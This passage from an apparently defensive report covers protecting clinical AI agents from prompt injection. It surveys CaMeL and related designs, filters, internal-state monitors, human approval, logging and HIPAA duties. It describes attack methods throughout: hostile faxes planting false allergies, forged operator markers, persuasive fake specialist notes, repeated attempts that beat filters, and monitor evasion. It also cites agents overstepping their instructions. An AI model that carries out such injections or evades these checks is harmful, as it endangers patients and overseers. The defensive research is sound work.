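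In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any data. Suppose a physician asks a copilot to send tomorrow's clinic list to the ward manager. The copilot plans to read the calendar and then message the manager, and the software allows no other calls. A hostile calendar entry can't add a tool call, but it can alter the message, for example by making the copilot leave out a patient. The pattern is also weak if the planned tools are broad. If an assistant plans only to find and move files, hostile text could still make it copy sensitive ones to a public drive.

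The map-reduce pattern processes each document in isolation. If a manufacturer recalled a pacemaker, a clinic could use a separate copy of the model to check each of 300 patient letters for that device, allowing only a yes or no answer. Ordinary code would then list the patients marked yes. A letter with malicious instructions could cause a wrong answer about its own patient, who might miss the recall, but it couldn't affect the other 299 answers. A language model can also combine the answers if they are too restricted to contain instructions.

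*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes separating reading from acting. A "privileged" model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A "quarantined" model reads the text and has no tools. Its answer is stored in a variable, which the privileged model can pass on by name without seeing the contents. A clerk could ask such an assistant to translate a patient's letter and save the translation in her chart. Hostile text in the letter couldn't trigger a tool call, but it could falsify the translation or put instructions in it for the next assistant that reads the chart.

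Code-then-execute extends this approach by having the privileged model write a complete program before the system reads any data. The program can repeat steps and include conditions, so it can handle requests such as checking every patient on tomorrow's list for a recent kidney test and drafting a reminder for those without one. Untrusted text can't add a step to the program, but it can change a value, and if a condition depends on that value, it can affect which of the planned steps run. If an outside report falsely mentioned a recent test, the program wouldn't draft the reminder.

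These patterns offer much less protection against hostile text in the user's own request. To address this, context minimisation removes the request from the context window once the model has acted on it, so the model writes its answer without seeing how the user worded the question. The wording could already have distorted the search, though. Both of the paper's medical case studies use context minimisation.

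### Two medical chatbots

The first case study is a chatbot that answers questions about a drug from its leaflet. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues trust the leaflets because the industry is heavily regulated, so the attacker is the user, who might get the chatbot to make an illegal statement, such as a claim about a competitor's drug. Even advice to see a doctor could be a problem, because it isn't in the leaflet. In the safer design, the model only finds the relevant passages and the software displays them unchanged, so every word of the answer comes from the leaflet. But a user could still persuade the model to skip a passage, such as the list of people who shouldn't take the drug.

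The other chatbot is an intermediary between patients and doctors. It summarises the patient's symptoms, searches a database for an answer, and asks a doctor if it finds none. Then it explains the result to the patient. The patient's text could distort what the chatbot presents as the doctor's opinion.

Deleting the patient's message before the chatbot writes its explanation helps, but hostile text could survive in the summary of symptoms. Developers can delete the summary too, but then the explanation can't respond to anything the patient said, and the summary could still mislead the doctor. A third design restricts the summary to a form without free-text answers, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say rules out prompt injection.

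The form is probably the most useful of these ideas for hospitals. Mindgard's tripled OxyContin dose reached the physician's summary as free text, and a form that accepted only listed symptoms would have kept it out. A patient could still report symptoms they don't have, and an honest patient might have a symptom the form doesn't list.

### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

Even with two models, an attacker can change what a tool call contains. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), using a request to send Bob a document. The quarantined model had to read Bob's address from a file of meeting notes. Hostile text in the notes could replace the address, so the intended tool would send the document to the wrong person. Their system, CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), records where each value came from and checks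 that record before it acts.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the method with a short program. A clinical version could start with a cardiologist who asks an assistant to send an appointment time to the practice that wrote a referral:

```
letter  = get_referral_letter()
address = ask_reader("Find the practice's email address", letter)
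time    = get_appointment_time()
send_message(to=address, text=time)
```

CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The planning model sees only the cardiologist's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes the program before anything opens the letter.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the letter and labels it with its source and the people who may read it.
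3. A reading model without tools finds the address. The answer has to be in the form of an email address, and it inherits the letter's "untrusted" label.
4. Before the message goes out, the interpreter gives a policy the tool's name, the values and their labels. The policy is a short function that allows or refuses the call. The clinic's policy could refuse any address that came from a letter and isn't on the approved list, or ask the cardiologist to confirm it.

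The labels follow simple rules, which Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. Only people who may read both of two sources may read something derived from them:

readers of the result = readers of source A ∩ readers of source B

Suppose the clerk and the cardiologist are allowed to read a referral, and the cardiologist and a psychiatrist are allowed to read a therapy note. Then only the cardiologist may read a summary of both documents.

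The company that supplies the planning model never sees the letter or the chart. Reading is easier than planning, so a hospital could run a smaller reading model on its own computers and keep patient data there.

CaMeL requires someone to write and update a policy for each tool. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, warn that an organisation with hundreds of software interfaces could end up with inconsistent rules. They also point out that CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it wouldn't stop a patient who attacks a portal chatbot directly. A summary could still repeat a hostile instruction from a document, and a staff member who reads it might follow the instruction.

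### What the protection costs

Researchers mostly test these designs on AgentDojo, whose 97 ordinary tasks involve office software, chat, banking and travel. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks in its original 2025 tests. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, tested an adapted version of CaMeL's published code. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%). SecureClaw completed 59 (61%), and few attacks on it succeeded.

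Researchers may not get the best performance from a competitor's system when they compare it with their own, and the two tests of CaMeL may have used different models. But *Kairos* (2026), which presents another alternative, also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. CaMeL's protection therefore seems to greatly reduce the number of tasks a system can complete, though the exact reduction is uncertain.

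The finding of zero successful attacks is also limited because AgentDojo's attackers mostly try to make an agent take actions the user didn't request. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attackers supplied false data instead of instructions, and 23.1% of these attacks succeeded against CaMeL with its normal policies. None succeeded with stricter policies.

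### Newer designs

CaMeL protects a single agent but can fail when agents pass work to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team of three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. A coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent and asked the third agent to send a summary to a colleague. The third agent treated the entire message, including hostile text from the database, as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Costello found a similar weakness when testing ServiceNow's agents.

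Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. Its interpreter blocks any instruction containing text from a tool's output. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attacks for each model and design.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
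| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this test can't show how much protection CaMeL adds for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might succeed. In *On Task, Off Track*, the attacks that worked best on the newest models produced a subtly wrong version of what the user wanted. Deciding the system's actions in advance would do little to prevent those attacks.

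Stronger models lost less usefulness. On a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

An agent's memory can also carry untrusted data into later actions. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that saves an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday at the user's request. If the invoice contains an attacker's bank account, the agent follows the steps the user wanted but pays the attacker. The paper's system stores each value with its label and shows the planning model only a description of what is stored. A patient's chart is also a kind of memory. If a false allergy kept the label "from a faxed letter", a copilot reading it months later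 could still treat it as unverified.

No attacks succeeded against SPA on AgentDojo, but turning on its label checks reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks mostly rejected plans that used outside data in important actions. Many legitimate tasks, such as booking an appointment from a referral letter, require using outside data this way.

An agent can also do harm by leaving something out. CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so it can't easily enforce a rule that every referral must eventually get a response. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check of the entire program before any tool runs. The clinic's rule could look like this:

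Always(letter received ⇒ Eventually(appointment booked or letter passed to staff))

The software works out the paths the program could take and checks whether any of them breaks the rule. If one does, the software sends the planning model a description of the problem, and the model rewrites the program. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. It also can't verify that the appointment is the right one.

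### The referral agent with a reader and a form

The clinic doesn't need all of CaMeL, because its letters lead to much the same steps each time. It can use the map-reduce pattern, with a model that reads one letter at a time and ordinary code that does everything else:

1. As in the previous version, the intake software opens a task and a matching program finds the patient's chart.
2. A reader, which is a model with no tools and no access to the chart, receives only the letter. It fills in a form with the specialty (8 choices), the urgency (2), the main reason for referral (40), any allergies (from a list of drugs), and whether the letter contains anything that doesn't fit the form (yes or no).
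3. Ordinary code checks that every value is on its list. If one isn't, or if something in the letter doesn't fit, the letter goes to a clerk.
4. The code then follows fixed rules. It books a routine cardiology referral into the first free routine slot, sends an urgent one to a nurse, and asks a clerk to check any allergy that isn't already in the chart.
5. The code drafts the note from a template, which marks each entry as coming from the letter, and sends the fixed message with the appointment time.

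No model writes a tool call in this design. Even if hostile text takes complete control of the reader, it can only change the answers on the form. Leaving allergies aside, the form can be filled in 8 × 2 × 40 × 2 = 1,280 ways. The clinic can check what the code does with each one before it starts using the system, whereas it could never test every possible letter.

The false penicillin allergy still results in a valid form, because penicillin is on the list of drugs, so only the clerk's check can catch it.

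Urgency is harder to check. If someone altered a genuine letter about chest pain, the reader might mark it "routine", and the code would book an appointment weeks away. The clinic could send every letter about chest pain to a nurse, but the reader also fills in the reason for referral, so the same text could falsify both answers. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a related problem in 14 AgentDojo cases, where the attack used the same type of action as the real task, so a rule about types of action can't separate the two.

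The cardiologist will probably want to read the original letter, so the clinic has to keep it in the chart, where a copilot could later read the hostile text. The letter needs to keep its "untrusted" label, and the copilot should either skip it or lose access to its tools after reading it. A free-text summary on the form would cause the same problem, because the reader could copy instructions from the letter into it.

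The form also creates work for staff, because a clerk has to handle any letter that doesn't fit it. A letter might ask for two appointments, or explain that the patient can come only on days when someone else can look after her father. If one letter in five didn't fit, a clinic that receives 15 letters an hour would have three an hour for the clerk.

### When the next step depends on the documents

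A common objection to these designs is that nobody can plan open-ended clinical work before reading the patient's documents. A physician who learns of kidney failure from an outside letter will review different drugs from one who learns of a new cancer. Agents in *PhysicianBench* can read notes, test results and medication orders, and then create prescriptions, referrals and messages. Such an agent should base its orders partly on what it finds in the notes.

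Patient records are also too long for even large context windows, averaging about 3 million tokens in *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025). An agent has to search them in stages, and one result often suggests the next search. There is some evidence that AgentDojo understates how much defences reduce task completion in work like this. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on more changeable tasks. With the best defence, agents completed 53.4% of the tasks under attack, compared with about 80% on AgentDojo.

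But a plan can include many possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that operate a computer's screen as a person would, where almost every step depends on what appears. Before the agent saw the screen, the planning model wrote a program with about 40 branches on average. A separate model then looked at the screen and answered narrow questions, such as whether a cookie banner was visible. This design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could still send the program down a branch they preferred by misleading the second model. Foerster and colleagues also acknowledge that such designs struggle when the untrusted document specifies the steps.

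Many clinical guidelines are already written as branches, such as what to do if a blood test exceeds a certain value, so planned branches could suit routine care better than diagnosis. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that it is unfair to compare protected agents with unprotected ones that act without asking anyone, because many real agents ask for approval before important actions. They therefore count how often an agent needs approval. Their system, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES, in which a model may read an untrusted document but then needs approval for consequential actions. PRUDENTIA also lets the user approve the document itself. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. On AgentDojo, this reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

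This shortcut would be risky for referral letters, because a clerk could approve a letter without seeing any tiny or faint text in it. Strict labels would also be awkward in a hospital, where charts are full of patients' messages and notes from other organisations. An agent that lost its permissions whenever it read such text would lose them for most patients.

The objection is convincing for diagnosis and treatment, where an assistant must read before it can reason, but the assistant doesn't also need the power to act on its conclusions. It could read the whole chart, with a search limited to that patient as its only tool, and propose an order for the clinician to place. Hostile text might still distort the proposal, but it couldn't place the order by itself. Referrals, reminders and bookings are more predictable, so developers can usually fix the steps in advance.

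Some hospitals will still want agents that do open-ended work and act on it, and for these agents a less strict design may be the only practical choice. One such design, Kairos, enforces security where the agent's actions reach other systems. Without an attack, it completed 51.7% of open-ended tasks, almost as many as an unprotected agent (53.3%). Only 1.7% of attacks on it succeeded, but under attack it completed just 37.1% of the tasks, compared with 55.5% for the unprotected agent.

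*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar choice at a healthcare technology company with nine agents in production. Among other protections, the company isolates the agents from the underlying computers, keeps their credentials in a separate program and restricts which outside addresses they can contact. These measures work without a plan and leave the choice of steps to the model, so hostile text can still misdirect an agent within those limits.

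## How much do filters, human approval and monitoring add?

The clinic's reader and form can still let through a false penicillin allergy or an urgent referral marked as routine. Stopping these attacks requires judging whether an entry is true. A filter could try to do this automatically, or a clerk could approve entries before they take effect. If both fail, the clinic needs records that let it find the false entry and undo the damage.

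### How filters and trained resistance work

An input classifier examines text before it reaches the assistant. Developers train the classifier on examples of hostile and harmless text, and it scores new text by its similarity to the hostile examples. If the score passes a threshold, the software blocks the text, removes a passage or adds a warning. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more genuine letters. The EchoLeak email got past a Microsoft classifier of this kind.

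The assistant's own model can be trained to resist manipulation, and this resistance has improved quickly. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports one benchmark in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15 attempts. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer.

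An output check examines what the model has produced. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that spent hundreds of rounds revising its attempts to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary code that checked each answer before the user received it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such code works well when it can recognise what must not get out. The clinic's code can likewise reject any message that differs from its template, but it has no rule for telling a real penicillin allergy from a false one.

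Some products use another model as the output check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such product, a programming agent. One filter scans whatever the agent's tools return and adds a warning if the text looks hostile. A second model checks each risky action before it runs. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the documents the agent read or the agent's explanations, so hostile text can't easily reach it. In Anthropic's tests, this second model blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions that overstepped the agent's instructions.

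The referral clinic would struggle to copy this design. The second model compares the action with the programmer's request, but the clinic's only request is in the letter. If the second model couldn't read the letter, it couldn't know whether the patient needed a cardiologist.

The benefit of a filter also depends on the model behind it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test, commissioned by Anthropic, of 72 attack scenarios, each tried ten times. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode's checks on, but the average success rate was only 0.09% with them off, so the test can't show much benefit from the checks. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's programming agent, automatic review reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. The attacks were developed against an older Claude model, so none was tailored to the models in the test.

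### Attackers who try again

A filter's published score usually comes from testing it on a fixed collection of attacks, but a real attacker can keep rewording a malicious letter until it gets past the filter. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks adapted to 12 published defences overcame most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences had originally been published with attack success rates near zero.

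Repetition helps the attacker even without any rewording. If each attempt has a chance *p* of passing and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 1% chance and 200 attempts, this gives 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, up from 63% for 100 attempts.

Real attempts aren't independent, because they all face the same filter and the same model. A letter that failed yesterday will probably fail again today, and some tasks are much harder to attack than others. In an extreme case, the 1% average could come from one kind of letter that always works and 99 kinds that never do. An attacker who picked one kind at random and sent it 200 times would still have only a 1% chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure can do considerably better.

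The table compares measured results with those expected under independence. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat and are for the model operating a computer through its screen without added safeguards.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
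|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts, but they keep rising. Added safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.6 only from 78.6% to 57.1%. The setting also matters, because all 200 attempts against the same model failed in a restricted programming task.

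A clinic can make repeated attacks harder by giving the attacker less feedback. Because the referral agent now messages only the patient and approved practices, a stranger who sends a fax gets no reply and can't easily tell which wording worked.

### Checking clinical claims against the patient's findings

*The Model Knows Better* shows why ordinary filters are weak against false medical content. The researchers added hostile passages to 591 exam-style patient cases, which a single model or a team of agents then answered. Of the eight kinds of passage, two contained an instruction to the model and six were written to persuade it, for example with a note that specialists had agreed on a certain treatment.

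An existing classifier, PromptGuard 2, caught every passage of the first kind but none of the persuasive ones. In one team running on the Qwen model, the false specialist note changed 38.3% of previously correct answers to the attacker's choice, with or without the classifier. Training a model to resist attacks also worked poorly. A version of Llama trained to ignore injected instructions still gave the attacker's answer in 54.7% of cases when it ran a team, compared with 60.9% for ordinary Llama. Without any attack, its accuracy was 61.9%, compared with 81.4% for ordinary Llama.

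The paper's own defence runs after the team has reached a decision:

1. A small model labels each sentence in the record as a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or as a judgment, such as a diagnosis or recommendation.
2. A larger model looks for any judgment that supports the team's decision. If there is none, the decision stands.
3. If there is one, the larger model checks every judgment against the findings and its own medical knowledge, without seeing the decision.
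4. The software deletes the judgments that fail, and the team decides again.

The labels stop hostile text from being used as evidence for its own claims. Without them, the false specialist note succeeded in 33–40% of cases in a smaller test, compared with 10% with the full defence.

The defence reduced attack success from 22–61%, depending on the system, to 4–7%. This is much better than the existing filters, but an attacker who could rewrite the passage up to five times after seeing the answer still succeeded in 27–35% of cases.

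The defence intervened in only about 1% of records without hostile text and changed 0.2% of correct answers. It did more harm when a record contained a true judgment that the model couldn't confirm. On the hardest questions, a true note raised one team's accuracy from 37% to 83%, but only to 52% with the defence on. In a hospital, the defence might delete a specialist's correct but unusual opinion, which may be the most valuable part of a referral letter.

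The defence also treats every finding as true, so it can't detect an altered laboratory value. The instructions for the labelling model class medical history as a finding, so a false report of a past reaction to penicillin would probably get through as evidence.

### Reading the model's internal state

A language model computes long lists of numbers while it reads and writes. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether these numbers can reveal an attack that isn't visible in the model's answer. They used a second program, a verbaliser, to turn the numbers into ordinary sentences. A judge model then checked those sentences and, separately, the answer for signs of manipulation. The judge wasn't given the patient's record, so hostile text in the record couldn't reach it directly.

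The researchers used 50 discharge letters and 19 medical images. The hostile text contained instructions either to leave the patient's illnesses out of a summary or to favour two particular drugs without saying why. One version was disguised as a hospital style guide, and the other used forged copies of the markers that show a model where its operator's instructions begin. The table shows how many of the 50 letters the judge flagged in each condition.

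| Condition | Gemma 3, from the answer | Gemma 3, from the internal state | Llama 3.3, from the internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omit illnesses, style guide | 2 | 49 | 49 |
| Omit illnesses, forged markers | 1 | 45 | 50 |
| Favour drugs, style guide | 12 | 39 | 17 |
| Favour drugs, forged markers | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| No attack, summary task | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| No attack, drug task | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The method worked best when the answer showed little sign of the attack. A summary that omits a kidney cancer can look like a good summary of a healthy patient, and two physicians who read a sample of the answers flagged almost none of these omissions. With images, the judge flagged 79–95% of attacks when it used Gemma's internal state and 21–53% when it used Gemma's answers.

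The fourth row shows a serious gap. Gemma recommended one of the attacker's drugs in all 50 of these cases, but the judge flagged only seven. On Llama, the judge flagged six attacked letters and six clean ones, so its flags did not help tell the two apart.

False alarm rates also varied. The clinic receives about 15 letters an hour, or 120 in an eight-hour day. At Gemma's rate of one in 50, it would get two or three false alarms a day, which a clerk could probably handle. At Llama's rate in the drug task, it would get about 14.

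These results may be too optimistic, because the judge's instructions described the kinds of attack in the test, and nobody has yet tried attacks designed to evade the monitor. The method also requires extra processing for every piece of the answer and access to the model's internal numbers. A hospital has that access when it runs an open model on its own computers, but usually not when it rents a model from a vendor.

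### What an approver has to see

If software can't tell whether an allergy is real, the clinic can ask a clerk to approve the entry. A prompt such as "Update chart from referral?" would give the clerk almost nothing to judge. For the penicillin entry, the screen should show:

- the exact action, which is to add a severe penicillin allergy to the structured allergy list
- the change to the record, with the list as it is now beside the list as it would become
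- the source text, with the passage from the letter, the page it came from and the sender's fax number

If the action sends something, the clerk also needs the recipient's full address and whether it is on the approved list.

Ordinary code should build this screen from the tool call. An explanation written by the agent could repeat the attacker's argument, which is why Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automatic judge. The clerk should see the text the model received as well as the page image, in case the fax contains hidden words. The software must carry out exactly what the clerk approved and request approval again if anything changes.

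Even a good screen doesn't show whether the patient is allergic. A clerk who phones the referring practice to check should use a number the clinic already has, not the one in the letter.

### How often clinicians accept wrong output

Clinicians often miss errors in AI output, even when their only task is to review it. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions. For each of these, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address the error adequately, and physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. All but one physician sent at least one reply with an error, according to Medical Economics. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

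Wrong advice can also turn a correct opinion into an incorrect one. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI system was simulated, so the exact figures may not apply to real practice. But an attack on an established assistant would follow the same pattern, with many correct answers before a false one.

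*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations given with AI recommendations don't consistently reduce this over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

### Approving every action or only the harmful ones

These studies covered advice and drafts, but a person approving an agent's work has to judge actions. The closest evidence comes from programming. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its agent and replaced one approval prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

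Anthropic published this study to support making the automatic check the default. The testers were also working on a practice project, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and a clerk may be more careful with a patient's chart. But the lower stakes don't easily explain why the testers caught fewer commands as the prompts accumulated.

The clinic would reach 50 prompts within an hour. If the agent writes a note, makes a booking and sends two messages for each letter, a clerk who approves every action gets 60 prompts an hour. Suppose the clinic instead requires approval only for new allergies, routine bookings for chest pain and messages to unlisted recipients. If one letter in ten involves one of these, the clerk gets one or two prompts an hour and has time to phone the practice.

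Some evidence suggests that people give larger decisions more attention. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests for single actions. Some of those rejections must come from people who prefer another plan, so the figures don't measure how well users detect danger.

Goh and colleagues recommend human approval for high-impact actions, such as changes to clinical records and new referrals. At a referral clinic, this rule would cover nearly everything the agent does. The clinic needs a narrower test, such as how much harm an action could do if nobody noticed it for a week. An unnecessary appointment is easy to cancel. A message with patient data can't be recalled, and a lost place on a waiting list may be impossible to recover, as happened to the gym customer. A false allergy is easy to delete from a record, but by then a physician may have chosen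 a less effective antibiotic because of it.

When only some actions need approval, attackers have a reason to aim for the ones that nobody checks. Ordinary code should therefore decide which actions need approval, and a clerk should review a random sample of the rest afterwards. The clinic can also plant a few false requests in the approval queue, with safeguards that keep them out of real charts. If clerks approve most of these requests, the approval step gives little protection.

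### Logs and alerts

An attack that passes every check may still leave traces. The most useful log would connect each tool call to the text the model read before it. For every letter, the clinic could record a task number, the letter itself, the version of each chart entry the software used, the completed form, each action and the name of anyone who approved it. An investigator who found a false allergy could then trace the entry to the letter and find everything else the same sender had caused. Recording pointers to stored versions, rather than complete copies of the model's input, would save space and create fewer extra copies of patient data.

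The agent must not be able to edit this log. TechInformed reports that several governments, in guidance on AI agents, recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. They also recommend independent monitoring systems that compare an agent's own reports with the system logs. At the clinic, such a system would compare the agent's report with the records system's count of charts opened and the intake software's count of letters.

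That comparison is a good basis for a bulk-access alert, because the rebuilt agent should open one chart per letter. Opening 60 charts is normal if 60 delayed letters arrive together, but opening 60 charts for 15 letters would suggest that someone had got around the gateway. The clinic should also set alerts for one sender naming many different patients and for several new allergies coming from the same fax number.

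A blocked action is also a warning. Anthropic's programming agent stops and asks for a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. The clinic can be much stricter. Its code follows fixed steps and should never request another patient's chart, so a single such request would justify stopping the agent.

None of these alerts would detect one false allergy in one chart. The clinic would probably learn of it from the patient or a pharmacist, so staff need a simple way to report an entry that looks wrong.

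### Stopping the agent and repairing the record

Someone on every shift should be able to stop the agent without waiting for its vendor. The fastest way is through the gateway, which can refuse all the agent's requests even if it still holds a valid token. Staff should then disable the service account, cancel any tokens that the agent could use to get new ones, and hold unsent messages. They have to keep the logs and the hostile letter, because the investigation depends on them. Stopping the agent doesn't undo the changes it has already made.

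To repair the records, the clinic can use the task numbers to list every entry, booking and message that came from the suspicious letter or from other letters by the same sender. Staff should mark a false allergy as an error and keep it visible in the chart's history. If they deleted it, a physician who had already changed a prescription because of it might never learn why it disappeared. They also have to look for copies in the cardiologist's summary, in letters to other practices and in records sent to other hospitals, because a copilot that reads one of those copies could put the allergy back in the chart.

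Some of the letter may be true, especially if an attacker altered a genuine referral, so the clinic should contact the patient and the referring practice before it cancels an appointment. Patients whose urgent letters the agent marked as routine need attention first, because their care may already be overdue.

Meanwhile, letters keep arriving at 15 an hour. If each takes a clerk ten minutes, the clinic needs two and a half clerks to keep up. A single clerk would fall behind by nine letters an hour, leaving a backlog of 72 after an eight-hour day. The clinic therefore needs a written procedure in which a nurse checks new letters for urgent cases before a clerk books the rest. Staff also need access to the original letters and the appointment system without going through the agent.

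The clinic should practise working with the agent switched off for a few hours every few months. Clerks who have relied on it for a year may have forgotten how to process a referral themselves, and a manager who expects chaos without it may hesitate to stop it when an alert arrives.

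## What do laws and official guidance require?

US law requires some of the measures described so far. The invented clinic must limit access to its records, log activity in them and tell patients about certain disclosures. Other measures, including most of those on human approval of an agent's actions, are only advice. Lawmakers wrote the main American rules long before AI agents existed, so the clinic has to work out how the rules apply to them.

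### The "minimum necessary" rule

The main American law on health data is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996. Its Privacy Rule applies to most healthcare providers and insurers. They must generally take reasonable steps to limit the use and disclosure of patient data to the minimum necessary for the purpose, according to the US health department's page *Minimum Necessary Requirement*.

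The rule has an exception for treatment. It doesn't limit what providers may request from or disclose to each other to treat a patient, so a hospital can send a cardiologist a complete chart.

The treatment exception covers disclosures and requests, not a clinic's use of its own records, so it doesn't free a referral agent from limits on its access to those records, even though the agent helps to arrange treatment. For internal use, HHS's *Minimum Necessary* says organisations must make reasonable efforts to limit access to staff who need it for their roles. An agent isn't a member of staff, but the clinic would struggle to defend giving the original referral agent access to every chart. "Reasonable" leaves room for argument, for example if the clinic's EHR offers only coarse permissions.

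### Access controls and logs

Under HIPAA's Security Rule, electronic records may be open only to "persons or software programs" that have been granted access rights, according to eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, the online text of the regulation. The clinic therefore has to decide what its agent may open.

The rule also requires a unique name or number for each user. The Military Health System's *Access Controls* (2022) explains that this lets an organisation connect a user with actions taken "by or on behalf of that user". If an agent works under a physician's login, the identifier no longer shows which of them acted.

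Organisations must also have ways to record and examine activity in systems that contain patient data, as D3Rx's *HIPAA Technical Safeguards (45 CFR 164.312)* summarises, so a log that nobody reads would fall short. The rule doesn't specifically require them to keep the text a model read before it acted.

The health department proposed a major update to the Security Rule in January 2025 but has not finalised it, so a vendor that presents the proposals as current law is wrong. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government moved its target from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists the update as a "long-term action". Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) says that the new date is an estimate and that the existing rule still applies.

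The Privacy Rule may change sooner. In July, Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026) gave August 2026 as the expected date, so the clinic should check the current text before relying on the details above.

### Contracts with AI vendors

A company that handles patient data on a provider's behalf is a "business associate" under HIPAA. The provider needs a contract that limits what the company may do with the data and requires it to protect the data and report breaches. If a clerk pastes a chart into a public chatbot without such a contract, the clinic has probably broken the law even if nobody attacks the chatbot.

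A clinic may sign one contract but depend on several companies. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) describes a clinical application that uses one company's model on another's servers, while other companies process the training data and connect the application to the hospital. Subcontractors that handle patient data have HIPAA duties too, but the council's *Health Industry Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) warns that healthcare organisations often can't see all the subcontractors and components behind a product.

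The council's governance guide recommends contracts that give the customer access to logs, notice of updates and incidents, help with audits, and the return or destruction of data when the contract ends. Access to logs is especially useful after a suspected attack, because the vendor may hold the only record of the model's inputs. A contract can't show that the product resists manipulation, so the clinic still has to test it.

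### An agent emails a chart to a stranger

Suppose a hostile fax makes the clinic's original referral agent email one patient's chart to an attacker. The clinic discovers this on 1 March. It would have to work through HIPAA's breach rules as follows:

1. **Did HIPAA permit the disclosure?** No. The stranger isn't treating the patient, so the exception for treatment doesn't apply. The clinic's good intentions don't make the disclosure lawful.
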